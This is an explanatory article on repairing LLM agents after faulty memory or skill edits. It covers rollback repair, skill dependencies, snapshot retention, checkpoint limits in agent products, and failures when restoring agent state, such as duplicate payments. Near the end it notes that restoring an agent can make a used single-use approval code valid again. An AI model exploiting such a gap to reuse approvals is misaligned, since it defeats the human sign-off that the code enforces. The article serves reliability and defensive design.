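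If the company has no edges for the first days of March, it can withdraw all 40 entries written since the edit. This takes 34 unaffected entries out of use, but it catches every entry that depends on version 8, as long as the company also withdraws older entries that the agent has changed since the edit. Tether tested a comparable shortcut, in which any failure made every earlier verdict unsettled. It was as safe as following the edges and needed 32% more checks. Tether recommends verifying everything when the edges are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

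### Repairing a failed run

MemoRepair repairs what an agent stores. But an agent that has just used a faulty memory has also made claims, planned steps and called tools, and someone may be waiting for a correct answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* describes a method for this situation called dependency-guided rollback repair. Its first author, Yiqi Wang, is also the first author of the papers on StateGraph and Tether and of the provenance survey.

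The method takes the faulty memories as given and builds a graph from the harness's log. The nodes include user requests, memories, claims, plans, tool calls, tool results and answers. The method follows edges such as a claim's citation of a memory to find a set $A_0$ of possibly affected nodes. It doesn't treat a step as suspect just because it came after a faulty one.

Some of these nodes may have other grounds. Let $S(v)$ be the evidence that a claim, plan or answer $v$ directly cites, not counting the user's request, and let $F$ be the faulty memories. The method keeps $v$ if

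$$S(v) \setminus (F \cup A_0) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if at least one source lies outside the affected set. Two affected claims can't save each other by citing one another. For a derived memory, the method looks further back for an unaffected origin, such as a tool result or a memory that the agent didn't derive from anything else.

One sound source is enough to keep a note, even if it supports only part of the claim. The note that small price differences from Halden are normal would therefore keep its old wording because of the contract, although the contract allows only 4% and only for freight. MemoRepair would withdraw the note and publish a new one based on the contract, which is slower but gives the agent the actual limit. StateGraph's rule is stricter as written, since it requires other evidence that supports the whole claim sufficiently, but a model has to judge what is sufficient.

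The next stage is selective replay, which deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the affected steps that could have influenced the final answer. It reuses sound results and always regenerates the answer. If a step changes something outside the agent, replaying it may repeat that change unless the tool can be reset or a compensating action is available.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support in which they had planted faults. They checked whether the agent answered correctly after the repair. When it did, they loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. The recurrence rate is the share of these repeats that went wrong. On GPT-4o, the strongest competing method was a model that read the failed run and wrote a repair plan itself. The table's last column gives the number of cases implied by the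 published percentages.

| Model and method | Correct after repair | Recurrence | Model calls per case | Correct both times, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, plan written by a model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 102 |
| GPT-4o, dependency-guided with broad replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 117 |
| GPT-4o, full memory reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 49 |
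| Gemini 3.6 Flash, dependency-guided repair | 73.3% | 9.1% | 5.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, plan written by a model | 74.0% | 10.8% | 8.4 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair | 66.0% | 6.1% | 5.5 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, plan written by a model | 61.3% | 19.6% | 6.4 | 74 |

On GPT-4o, the method was best at correcting the answer, but the error recurred more often than with the model-written plan. Replaying nearly everything lowered the recurrence rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. With the two newer models, the method no longer did worse than the plan on recurrence. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences, such as 100 cases against 99, are not meaningful.

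Most of the recurrences on GPT-4o came from stale memories, which should have been replaced but were still in the store. The method corrected 32 of these 34 cases, but 25 of the 32 then failed again. One likely reason is that the newer memory was missing, because the researchers had removed it when they planted the fault. Deleting the old memory then leaves the agent with neither, unless the replay writes the newer one again. The company avoids this problem with the matching skill itself because it has version 7 to restore, but it may not with a derived note that has no earlier version.

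The agent answered slightly fewer cases correctly with the check for independent support (85.3%) than without it (88.0%). But the check saved some model calls and preserved all the sound memories, whereas the agent lost 1.4% of them without it. These benefits may matter more in an agent with a large store of useful notes than they did in these small cases.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about entries like the six in the invoice case. The method examined 143 derived memories, 141 of which had independent support, and quarantined none. The experiment mostly tested removing faulty memories that the researchers had already identified and then correcting an answer.

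The method's rule for unsupported derived memories would also work poorly for the company. It quarantines such a memory only if it contains a detail from the faulty one, such as a number or a date, that doesn't appear in any sound memory. The onboarding skill contains "5%", so the method would quarantine it unless the store also held a sound note about, say, a 5% discount. The note that small differences from Halden are normal contains no number, so it would stay in use even if there were no contract.

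## Skills that depend on one another, and known-good snapshots

Influence edges record what the agent used when it wrote an entry, but not what a skill needs to run, which can be different. Once the matching skill is back at 0.5%, other skills may stop working properly even though nothing is wrong with their own text.

### Three kinds of dependency

Suppose that, besides raising the limit, the 1 March edit that created version 8 of the matching skill added a useful field, `price_difference`, to the approval record the skill produces. On 6 March the agent wrote a payment skill that reads this field. It pays an invoice if the difference is under €50 and otherwise sends it to an accountant. The agent worked from an employee's description of the field and didn't have version 8 in its context, so no influence edge leads from version 8 to the payment skill. The payment skill therefore counts as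 one of the 34 sound entries from those eleven days, but it needs a field that version 7 doesn't produce.

The payment skill has a format dependency on the matching skill, meaning it relies on the format of that skill's output. If a script reads the record, it will probably stop with an error that somebody notices. If the model reads the record, it may treat the missing difference as zero. An invoice €200 above a €40,000 order is just within the 0.5% limit, and the agent would then pay it without asking the accountant.

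A call dependency exists when one skill's instructions include running another. In the company's month-end skill, written in January, the agent runs the matching skill on every open invoice. This call still works after the rollback because version 7 has the same name and takes the same input. If the agent had created the matching skill on 1 March, rolling it back would have meant removing it, and the month-end skill would then call a skill that no longer existed.

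An adjustment dependency, in which the agent rewords one skill to make up for how another works, is harder to see. The company's dispute skill handles invoices that the matching skill has stopped. Under the 5% limit, the matching skill stopped only large overcharges, so on 4 March, at an accountant's request, the agent changed the dispute skill to refuse the invoice and suspend the order. After the rollback, the matching skill stops an invoice for €1,006 on an order of €1,000, and the dispute skill suspends the order because of a €6 difference. Each skill's text is reasonable by itself, and neither mentions the other's limit.

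One condition covers all three kinds. Let $O(v)$ be everything that version $v$ of a skill offers to others, including its name, its output fields and its behaviour, and let $N(x)$ be what another skill $x$ needs. Going back from version 8 to version 7 breaks $x$ if

$$N(x) \cap \big(O(v_8) \setminus O(v_7)\big) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if $x$ needs something that only version 8 offers. A program can easily list names and fields. It is much harder to list behaviour such as "stops only large overcharges".

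### What SkillOps records

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system for maintaining a library of skills. Each skill has a contract with five parts: the conditions for using it, the operation it performs, the typed output it produces, a check on that output, and its known failures. The system compares these contracts and records the relationships between skills as four types of edge.

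| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dependency | The output of one skill meets part of another's conditions |
| Compatibility | The output of one skill has a type that the other accepts |
| Redundancy | Two skills have equivalent conditions and outputs |
| Alternative | Two skills serve the same goal by different operations |

When SkillOps plans a task, it lets one skill follow another only if both a dependency edge and a compatibility edge connect them. If only the dependency edge exists, SkillOps inserts an adapter, a small conversion step between the two skills.

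In principle, this suits the payment skill. Its contract would require an approval record with a price difference, so the compatibility edge should disappear when the company reverts the matching skill to version 7, which doesn't supply one. In the published implementation, though, the edge might stay. SkillOps inserts an adapter only when the overlap between the two types, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both, falls below 0.3. If the types were lists of fields, and version 7 produced only five of the six that the payment skill expects, the overlap would be 0.83 and SkillOps would treat the skills as compatible.

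It records calls only indirectly. The month-end skill gets a dependency edge if its contract lists the matching skill's output as something it needs. If the author mentioned the call only in the instructions, the contracts don't show it.

The main gap is in tracking adjustments between skills. A dependency edge may well connect the matching skill to the dispute skill, because the first passes stopped invoices to the second. But both versions of the matching skill produce the same type of stopped invoice, so no edge changes when the company switches versions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss complex conflicts between skills.

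SkillOps was tested on 185 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, using three samples of 200 skills. A task counted as solved only if the planned actions exactly matched the annotated ones. SkillOps solved 79.5% of the tasks. The strongest competitor, in which GPT-4o-mini ranked the skills and planned from that ranking, solved 70.6%. SkillOps solved only 64.6% without the edges between skills, and 13.2% without adapters. Keeping track of which outputs fit which inputs mattered in this setting.

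The lead over the competitor is less certain. In a separate check, the same planner also solved 79.5% of tasks when given the exact arguments for each one, but the paper says every method in the main comparison received those arguments too. Cleaning the library without changing the agent that used it added only 0 to 2.9 percentage points across seven agents. None of these tests involved reverting a skill.

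One part of the system could nevertheless be useful after a rollback. It passes risk along dependency edges, so that a skill becomes suspect when something it relies on is suspect:

$$R_{k+1}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{local}}(s) + \alpha \max_{s' \in \text{Parents}(s)} R_k(s').$$

Here $R_{\text{local}}(s)$ is the skill's own risk, the parents are the skills whose output it uses, and $\alpha$ sets how much risk it inherits. For example, if $\alpha = 0.4$, the matching skill has a risk of 0.9 because somebody has just changed it, and the payment skill's own risk is 0.1, then the payment skill's total risk is $0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42$. With a threshold of 0.4, the company would check the payment skill even though its text hasn't changed. The measured benefit was half a percentage point, or one task in 185, and the paper lists the lack of any improvement among its limitations.

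### Edit histories and destructive edits

A record of why somebody changed a skill can reveal the adjustments that contracts leave out. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record for a system in which a strong teacher model helps a weaker student model. When the student fails a task, an editing agent compares the two models' attempts and writes a patch for the skill library. The student then retries the task with the patched library, and if it succeeds, the system keeps the patch.

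For every change, the history stores the operation (add, modify, delete or skip), the text, the reason, and links to the runs that led to it. The student sees only the titles and instructions, while the editing agent can also read the reasons and open the old runs. If the dispute skill had such a history, the entry for 4 March might read "stopped invoices are now all more than 5% over". A search for entries that mention the matching skill's limit would find it.

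Shi and colleagues also describe what happens when an editing agent works without this history. One spreadsheet rule contained an algorithm for bonuses that vary by income tier, including how to read currency values and cap the amounts in each tier. A later patch, for a task about conditional sums, pushed the rule towards a general instruction to write executable code instead of pseudo-code. The patch fixed a real failure but weakened the earlier bonus calculation. The test for accepting patches couldn't detect this because it only required the student to succeed on the current task.

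Rolling back the later patch would restore the bonus algorithm and bring back the conditional-sum failure. With the history available, the editing agent looked up the earlier runs and kept the two pieces of advice as separate rules.

Removing access to the history lowered the average score over five benchmarks from 66.8% to 58.7%. Most of the loss was in spreadsheets (24.3% to 14.6%) and mathematics (54.8% to 27.4%), and the other three benchmarks changed by less than two points each. The number of spreadsheet rules rose from 6 to 50, many of them tied to particular cells. Each score comes from a single run with one pair of models, and the experiment doesn't separate damage caused by overwritten rules from damage caused by clutter. The bonus case is a clear example of a destructive edit, but these results don't show how common such edits are.

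### Keeping old versions without using them

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns skills into small programs that monitor an agent and intervene. For example, if a search agent is about to answer before reading any document, a skill program can replace the answer with a reading step. When the system improves a program, it saves the result under the next version number and keeps the old version on disk so researchers can replay earlier runs. The agent loads only the highest version of each program.

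This archive serves an investigator well and an administrator less well. To go back from version 2 to version 1, the administrator would have to save the old program again as version 3 or take version 2 out of the folder. Nothing in the numbering shows which versions of different programs were in use together, either. The system does log each decision to accept or reject a program, and from a complete log anyone could reconstruct the set that was active at time $t$:

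$$S(t) = \{\text{latest version of } e \text{ accepted by time } t : e \text{ was active at } t\}.$$

If the invoice agent's store keeps a full dated history of every entry, the company can rebuild the 28 February set in the same way, even without a snapshot from that day. But the company has to test the rebuilt set before treating it as good.

### Four responses

On the afternoon of 12 March, after reverting the matching skill, the company finds that the payment and dispute skills aren't working correctly. It can do nothing more, revert those two skills as well, restore the whole set of entries from 28 February, or write a corrected version. The corrected version, version 10, would have the text of version 8 with the limit set to 0.5%.

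| Response | Payment skill | Dispute skill | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the matching skill only | Lacks a field | Too strict | Nothing from the rest of the store, but two skills misbehave |
| Revert it with its dependents | Withdrawn | Back to its February wording | The payment skill and any good edits to the dispute skill since 4 March |
| Restore the set of 28 February | Gone | Back to its February wording | All 40 new entries and all later edits to older ones |
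| Write a corrected version | Works | Too strict until somebody edits it | The time to write and test new text |

Reverting one skill is quick and easy to explain, and it is enough when nothing written since depends on the change. In an emergency, it is also a reasonable first step, as long as the company keeps the payment queue stopped until it has checked whatever depends on the change.

The company can revert the dependent skills as well only if it can find them. A trace along influence edges would miss both skills here, and SkillOps would probably flag the payment skill at best. With little effort, the company could also list every skill created or edited after 1 March that runs before or after the matching skill. Here that list is short enough to read, and it includes the dispute skill.

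Restoring a whole set avoids this search. The entries of 28 February worked together on that day, so the dispute skill's old wording fits the old limit even if nobody knew they were connected. This is the strongest reason to restore a set instead of a single skill. However, the agent loses everything it has learned since, and the poor results of the full memory reset in the repair experiments suggest that this loss can be serious.

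The company can recover part of that loss by copying out the 34 sound entries before the restore and adding them back afterwards. But they won't all work with the restored skills, because "sound" meant only that they didn't come from the faulty text. The payment skill needs a field that the matching skill will lack again after the restore.

The corrected version is the best choice for this fault because one number is wrong, everybody agrees on the right one, and the new field is worth keeping. The company still has to change the dispute skill, since the corrected matching skill again stops small overcharges. A correction is riskier when the fault is harder to identify. If the skill were a page of advice on judging unusual invoices, a rewrite might fix one case and spoil another, as the bonus example shows, and the old text would have the advantage of a track record.

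A system can also test a correction against past runs before accepting it. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a rubric, a set of observable criteria meant to separate successful runs from failed ones, and keeps a limited store of the skill's past runs. A revised rubric becomes the next version only if, on those runs, it disagrees with the actual outcomes no more often than the current rubric, rejects no larger a share of the successes, and has at least as high a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures).

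This rule would have blocked the loss of something that past runs support, but it works only if the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose the store holds 300 runs marked as successes only because nobody complained. A rubric with the 5% limit accepts all 300. With the 0.5% limit, it rejects the 30 that fall between the two limits, or 10% of the total, so the rule would block the correction and leave the fault in place. The company would first have to relabel those 30 runs.

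### What "known-good" has to specify

A known-good snapshot is a saved set of entries that passed stated checks at a stated time. People often use the label without stating the checks or the time, and then it means only that nobody had reported a problem yet.

The tests determine which faults the label rules out. About 7.5% of the March invoices (30 of 400) fall between the two limits. If the company tests each nightly snapshot on 20 invoices drawn at random from a similar mix, the chance that none of them can expose the 5% limit is

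$$(1 - 0.075)^{20} \approx 0.21.$$

About one in five random sets of 20 invoices would therefore miss the fault, and if the company reused one of those sets every night, it would miss the fault every night. Two chosen invoices, one 0.4% above the order and one 0.6% above, would work better than 20 random ones. The expected answers have to come from a person or company policy, because version 8 will pass any test that treats the agent's past approvals as correct.

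Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of checks can matter. They let a system add new skill programs while they trained the model, then measured accuracy on questions that need several web searches.

| Checks on new skill programs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new programs added | 59.3% |
| Added without checks | 36.3% |
| The program runs without errors | 48.8% |
| A stronger model approves it | 47.2% |
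| Both checks | 60.3% |

With either check alone, the library ended up worse than if it had never grown, even though everything in it had passed a test and somebody could have labelled the library good. Using both checks gained only one point, which may be noise.

A snapshot also passed its tests with a particular model and particular tools, which may have changed since. Li lists drift in tasks, tools, underlying models and safety constraints among the reasons a skill library goes stale. For example, if the ordering system renamed a field on 5 March and the agent updated its skills the next day, restoring the 28 February snapshot brings back the old name, but the ordering system still uses the new one.

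The effects of changing the model are less predictable, because a skill's text affects behaviour only through how the model interprets it. Suppose an older model tended to overlook small differences, so the skill says "when in doubt, stop the invoice". A newer, more cautious model may have doubts about every third invoice and stop them all, even though the restored text is identical.

The published evidence for this is indirect. In the study of skill programs, one program shortened search queries of more than 15 words. After the researchers trained the model further, the program no longer acted on any of the cases where it had acted before, apparently because the model had stopped writing such long queries. A program that responded to complex questions usually kept acting, since training doesn't change the question. Shi and colleagues found that their student model averaged 59.0% with patches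 that hadn't been tested on it, and 66.8% when the system tested each patch on it and revised the ones that failed. Neither experiment loads an old skill into a newly released model, but both suggest that a test result applies only to the skill text and model that were tested together. The company should therefore rerun the tests on the restored set, with the model and tools it uses on 12 March, before it reopens the payment queue.

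The company calls the 28 February snapshot clean because it predates the 5% limit, but the snapshot may contain other faults. Suppose that in January the agent wrote a rule that compares prices without converting currencies. All suppliers billed in euros, so the rule passed every test and caused no harm until the first invoice in Swiss francs arrived on 9 March. Every snapshot taken since the rule was written contains it. A fault like this shows up only when an input triggers it, which may be the day after a restore.

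Libraries can easily accumulate faults like this. Under SKILL-V, the agent can use a new skill immediately, before there is a rubric to test it. Liu and colleagues report that a few skill programs account for most of the activity in their system, so the others are rarely used. A snapshot taken after a quiet month may contain dozens of skills that have never been tested or used in a real task.

A useful label would therefore list when the snapshot was taken, the test cases and their results, the model, the tool versions, and the entries that no test used. It should also be open to correction, because if somebody discovers the currency rule, the snapshot of 28 February needs a warning, just as those from 1 to 11 March do.

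### When the fault comes to light late

The value of snapshots depends on how quickly somebody finds the fault. With nightly snapshots, the last one without the 5% limit is from 28 February. Restoring it on 12 March discards all 40 entries written since, of which 34 are sound. The agent writes about 3.6 entries a day, so each further day's delay in finding the fault would mean losing about three more sound ones. If somebody had noticed the limit on the morning of 2 March, the same restore would have discarded around four entries in total.

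If the company deletes snapshots after seven days, it has no clean one left. On 12 March it holds those of 5 to 11 March, and every one of them contains version 8. It would have lost the last clean snapshot on about 7 March, five days before anybody knew that it mattered. Let $f$ be the time of the fault, $d$ the time of discovery and $\Delta$ the interval between snapshots. The last clean snapshot is at most $\Delta$ older than the fault, so one is certain to survive if the company keeps each snapshot for at least

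$$R = (d - f) + \Delta.$$

For the invoice agent, this is eleven days plus one. Nobody knows $d - f$ in advance, so the company has to estimate it from the checks it relies on. If the only reliable check is an accountant's comparison of payments with orders at the end of each month, a fault can go unnoticed for a month, so keeping snapshots for less than 32 days makes little sense.

To retain older snapshots without keeping every nightly one, the company could keep nightly snapshots for a week, weekly ones for three months and monthly ones for a year. A weekly snapshot of 22 February would then still exist on 12 March, though restoring it would erase another six days of entries. Skills and notes are mostly short texts, so storage space is seldom a problem. Personal data may be a problem, because a customer's details stay in every old snapshot after the company has deleted them from the live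 store.

Agent products often have much tighter limits because their checkpoints are meant for mistakes that a user notices within the hour. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes a Hermes Agent feature that saves a project's files before the agent changes them. The feature is off by default. When it is on, Hermes takes at most one checkpoint per folder per conversation turn and keeps the latest 20 for each project.

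The invoice agent handles about 36 invoices a day. If each invoice takes one turn that writes a file in the same folder, 20 checkpoints cover little more than half a day. A limit on the number of checkpoints therefore gives the busiest agents the shortest history. All projects also share a 500 MB limit on the checkpoint store. When the store exceeds that limit, Hermes drops the oldest checkpoints from each project in turn but leaves every project at least one. Heavy work on another project could therefore shorten the invoice agent's history.

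According to Nous Research, Hermes by default deletes the checkpoints of any project it hasn't touched for seven days. If the company stops the agent on 12 March and investigates for two weeks, the cleanup may delete the evidence. The company can avoid this by copying the checkpoint store first or turning off the automatic cleanup.

Claude Code has more generous limits. According to Anthropic, it creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. It deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user changes that period. If the invoice agent ran as one long session with a prompt for each invoice, 100 checkpoints would cover less than three days. If it started a new session every morning, no session would reach the limit, and the snapshots from 1 March would last until about the end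 of the month. On 12 March the company could then still restore whatever the checkpoint covers to its state before the edit.

Anthropic describes these checkpoints as a tool for quick recovery within a session and recommends version control, such as Git, for permanent history. The same division makes sense for skills and memories. If the company commits the agent's whole store to a repository every night, it can retrieve version 7 and the rest of the set from 28 February however late somebody finds the fault, as long as it still has the repository.

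## Restoring an earlier state of the whole agent

The nightly repository contains only text. A working agent also has a conversation, a position in its current job, working files and running programs. Many products save some of these in checkpoints. After an afternoon of looking for leftovers, the company may want to return the whole agent to its 28 February state and start again from there. How much this would restore depends on the recovery boundary, the part of the agent's state that a checkpoint saves and restores.

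### What a restore puts together

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model an agent as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the project files and a running tool. A checkpoint covers some set $K$ of these parts. Let $s_i$ be the saved state of part $i$, $\rho_j$ the state of an uncovered part $j$ after the restore, and $W_t$ the outside world at the time $t$ of the restore. The agent resumes from

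$$\hat{X} = \big((s_i)_{i \in K},\; (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\; W_t\big).$$

Restoring the agent returns its saved parts to their earlier state. A part that wasn't saved may be in a newer state, if it kept running, or in an even older one, if a crash forced it to start from scratch. The outside world stays as it is now.

Suppose the company keeps the agent's skills in a project folder and its memories in a separate database, and restores only the folder. On 12 March the agent then has the 28 February version of its matching skill, its Halden notes from early March, and a bank account with 22 payments already made under the 5% limit. That combination never existed before the restore. The agent lacks what Wu and colleagues call "execution continuity", which requires everything it carries across a restore to fit together as it would have in some uninterrupted run. A restore can fail this requirement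 even if it copies back every saved file perfectly.

### Where the boundary runs

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three common boundaries. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Boundary | System | What it saves | When it saves | Does the matching skill return to 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps | Only if the saved workflow state contains the skill's text |
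| Project files | Hermes | Files in the project folder | Before the agent changes files | Yes, if the skill is in that folder |
| Project files | Cline | Workspace files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Yes, if the skill is in the workspace |
| Whole machine | E2B | Disk, memory and running programs | When a developer's program requests it | Yes, if the skill is on that machine |

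LangGraph is a framework for building agents out of connected steps. After a restore, it reruns every step beyond the checkpoint, including calls to the model and to tools. According to its documentation, CrewAI, a similar framework, skips the tasks that a restored job had already completed. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a formal study of how workflows restart, casts some doubt on this. It includes a fault, modelled on CrewAI's restore, in which the job starts again from its first task with the restored state already loaded.

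The two file-based systems treat the conversation differently. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. According to Nous Research, it skips by default any file that somebody has changed since the agent last wrote it. In the reconciliation file, this would keep both the accountant's notes and the agent's faulty lines. Hermes does not save files larger than 10 MB, and it takes no checkpoints when the agent's terminal runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files.

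E2B supplies isolated cloud machines called sandboxes. Restoring a snapshot creates a new sandbox, and the original keeps running unless somebody stops it. If the company restored the invoice agent this way and forgot to stop the old sandbox, two agents would work through the same inbox.

### The documented limits of Claude Code

Anthropic lists several gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints that would affect the matching skill. A checkpoint tracks only the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent changed "0.5%" to "5%" with a terminal command instead, a rewind would not restore the 0.5%. A rewind also leaves in place most edits by sub-agents, and normally those by people and other sessions. It skips linked files, so a SKILL.md that several projects share through a link would keep its current text. The user then sees a warning with the number of skipped files.

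The checkpoints belong to a session, so even a successful rewind may cover only one day's work. If the invoice agent starts a new session each morning, rewinding the 1 March session undoes the edit to the matching skill but not the 4 March change to the dispute skill, which belongs to another session.

Claude Code users can restore the code, the conversation or both. In the software kit that developers use to build their own agents on Claude Code, the rewind function restores files but leaves the conversation intact, according to Anthropic. After a rewind, the agent could have a skill file that sets the limit at 0.5% and, earlier in its context, its own statement that it has raised the limit to 5%.

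### Five ways a correct restore goes wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five failures. An attacker can provoke them, but each can also happen by accident.

The simplest problem is missing state. Suppose an agent checks a deployment file and records that the file is valid. The record is inside the recovery boundary, but the file is on a temporary disk outside it. After a crash, the system rebuilds the disk from a template and restores the record, so the agent may deploy a file that nobody has checked.

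Even when a checkpoint covers both the conversation and the files, the two can be inconsistent. Suppose an agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the conversation from after the tests but the file from before the repair, and the agent submits the vulnerable version. To rule this out, a checkpoint must be causally consistent: if one saved part reflects an event, the others must reflect everything that event depended on. Restoring files and conversation separately can easily violate this requirement.

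Outside facts may have changed since the checkpoint. In the paper's example, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. After one of them leaves, a restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee. The invoice agent noted Halden's new postal address on 6 March, so a restore to 28 February would bring back the old one.

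Vague wording adds to this problem. Across all their runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). A saved plan to pay "everything due this week" covers different invoices on 28 February and 12 March. Writing the dates into the plan avoids this.

A restored agent may also choose differently the second time. For example, an agent tests new software with a random sample of its checks before releasing it. One check finds a defect, but the agent crashes before it saves the result. After the restore, it draws another sample, misses the defect and releases the software. The model's own choices also vary between runs, especially where the saved state doesn't specify what to do next, what counts as success or how the environment is set up. A person's approval of the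 first run's plan may then be applied to a different plan.

The last failure is that the restored agent has no record of a change it made in an external system. For example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key, receives it and crashes before recording it. The restored agent asks again and gets a second key, which it manages properly. The first key still works, but nobody knows it exists.

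### How often the failures occur

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore function and checked for the five failures. The table shows the percentage of each system's runs in which a failure appeared, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Missing state | Parts that disagree | Changed outside facts | Different second run | Forgotten effects |
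|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 65.7 | 4.9 |
| CrewAI | 94.5 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
| Hermes | 73.2 | 69.2 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Cline | 81.8 | 71.8 | 0 | 79.3 | 1.2 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 15.9 | 50.4 | 0.3 |
| All five | 67.2 | 28.2 | 11.4 | 67.7 | 2.3 |

Differences in what each system saves explain much of the pattern. LangGraph and CrewAI save everything they cover at the same moment, so the saved parts agree, but they don't save files. Hermes and Cline do save files, but often fail to keep them in sync with the conversation. E2B saves files and memory together and had neither problem. A whole-machine snapshot would still miss anything the agent stores elsewhere, such as in a hosted memory database.

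The systems take checkpoints at different moments, so the table isn't a ranking. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. CrewAI has a zero for changed outside facts because its checkpoints in this test came at the start of a task, before the agent had learned any outside facts.

The percentages also don't show how many of the failures would have done harm. An AI agent decided which parts of the state were important, and it counted any part whose change could alter the task's outcome. A "different second run" means that at least one of three repeats took a different path on something important, and the new path may have been just as good. The researchers also inspected every case by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 99.5% of the time, which supports the counts under those definitions.

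The figure for forgotten effects, however, is probably far too low for an agent like the company's invoice agent, which sends payments and emails all day. Most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated rooms, so few had lasting external effects for an agent to forget.

### Why the bank pays twice

Zheng and colleagues tested how restoring an agent to a checkpoint affects payments. Their agent, Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B, made transfers through a simulated bank. The checkpoint was saved after the agent verified the transfer but before it paid. The bank made the transfer twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one, so the restore caused the duplicates. Ten trials with one model are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A true rate of 74%, which would still be alarming for a payment system, would produce duplicates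 in all ten trials about one time in twenty.

The simulated bank did check for duplicates. Like many payment services, it expected each request to carry a unique reference and would have recognised a repeated one. This works for an ordinary program, which sends the same request again after an error. But the agent had written the reference itself, and the restore had removed it. Say the agent pays Halden €1,000 under the random reference 7f3a, then crashes and returns to the checkpoint. With no record of the payment, it makes up a new reference, c91e, and sends another request. The bank finds no earlier request with that reference. It can't refuse just because the amount and recipient match, since customers often have good reason to pay somebody the same amount twice.

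The bank's records then show two payments with different references, and neither looks wrong. An accountant would have to notice that both settle the same invoice.

Users of other systems have had similar problems. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports on 12 agent frameworks, including cases where CrewAI resent emails and the automation tool n8n repeated charges after retries. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The user reports show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

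Changing whether the agent pays or records the payment first only changes which mistake a crash can cause. If the agent pays first and crashes before recording the payment, it pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the supplier gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 small jobs that involved payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first went wrong in 90 jobs and recording first in 93. Real crashes rarely hit that exact moment, so the failure rate in daily use would be much lower.

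### References, logs and approvals

The company can keep the bank's duplicate check working by setting the payment reference before saving the checkpoint. The restored agent then reads that reference from its saved state and sends it again, so the bank recognises the payment as a duplicate.

This is enough after a crash, when the checkpoint is minutes old. It isn't enough for a return to 28 February, because the references for March's invoices didn't exist yet. A program could instead compute each reference from the supplier's name and the invoice number, such as HALDEN-2217, so that the reference is the same whatever the agent remembers. The bank also has to keep references for as far back as the agent can be restored. If it deletes them after a day, then on 12 March it will accept a repeat of a payment it made on 2 March.

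Emails and many other actions have no reference that the recipient checks, so the company needs a log of external effects that lies outside the recovery boundary. Zheng and colleagues propose such a log, called ACRFence. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call with its arguments. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the old result without acting again. If the call differs in substance, for instance in the recipient, the program blocks it until a new branch of work is explicitly started.

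The design is sensible, but Zheng and colleagues tested the failure and had not yet evaluated the remedy. They acknowledge that the comparing model can misjudge a call. For example, if a supplier charges the same €1,000 service fee every month, the model could mistake the March payment for a repeat of February's and return February's confirmation, and the March fee would go unpaid. Comparing invoice numbers would prevent this error without a model.

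A log has the same gap between acting and recording. Programs usually narrow it by recording the intention before acting and the result afterward. If a crash leaves an intention without a result, the program checks with the bank whether the payment went through. This works only with services that allow such a check.

After a return to 28 February, the log would be most useful if the agent could read it too. If the agent's list of handled invoices was also restored, the agent will go through the 400 invoices again. It will try to repeat the payments for invoices that pass under either limit, and the log will catch these. But it will now stop the €1,040 invoice at 0.5% without attempting a payment. If the log is checked only when the agent tries to pay, the agent will write to the supplier to query the price on an invoice that the company has already paid.

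Restoring an agent can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves one payment with a single-use code, and the agent uses it. If the agent is then restored to the moment just after the approval, the code looks unused again. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a server that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again in both of two attempts. A server that kept its own list of used codes rejected every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows directly from how the servers work.

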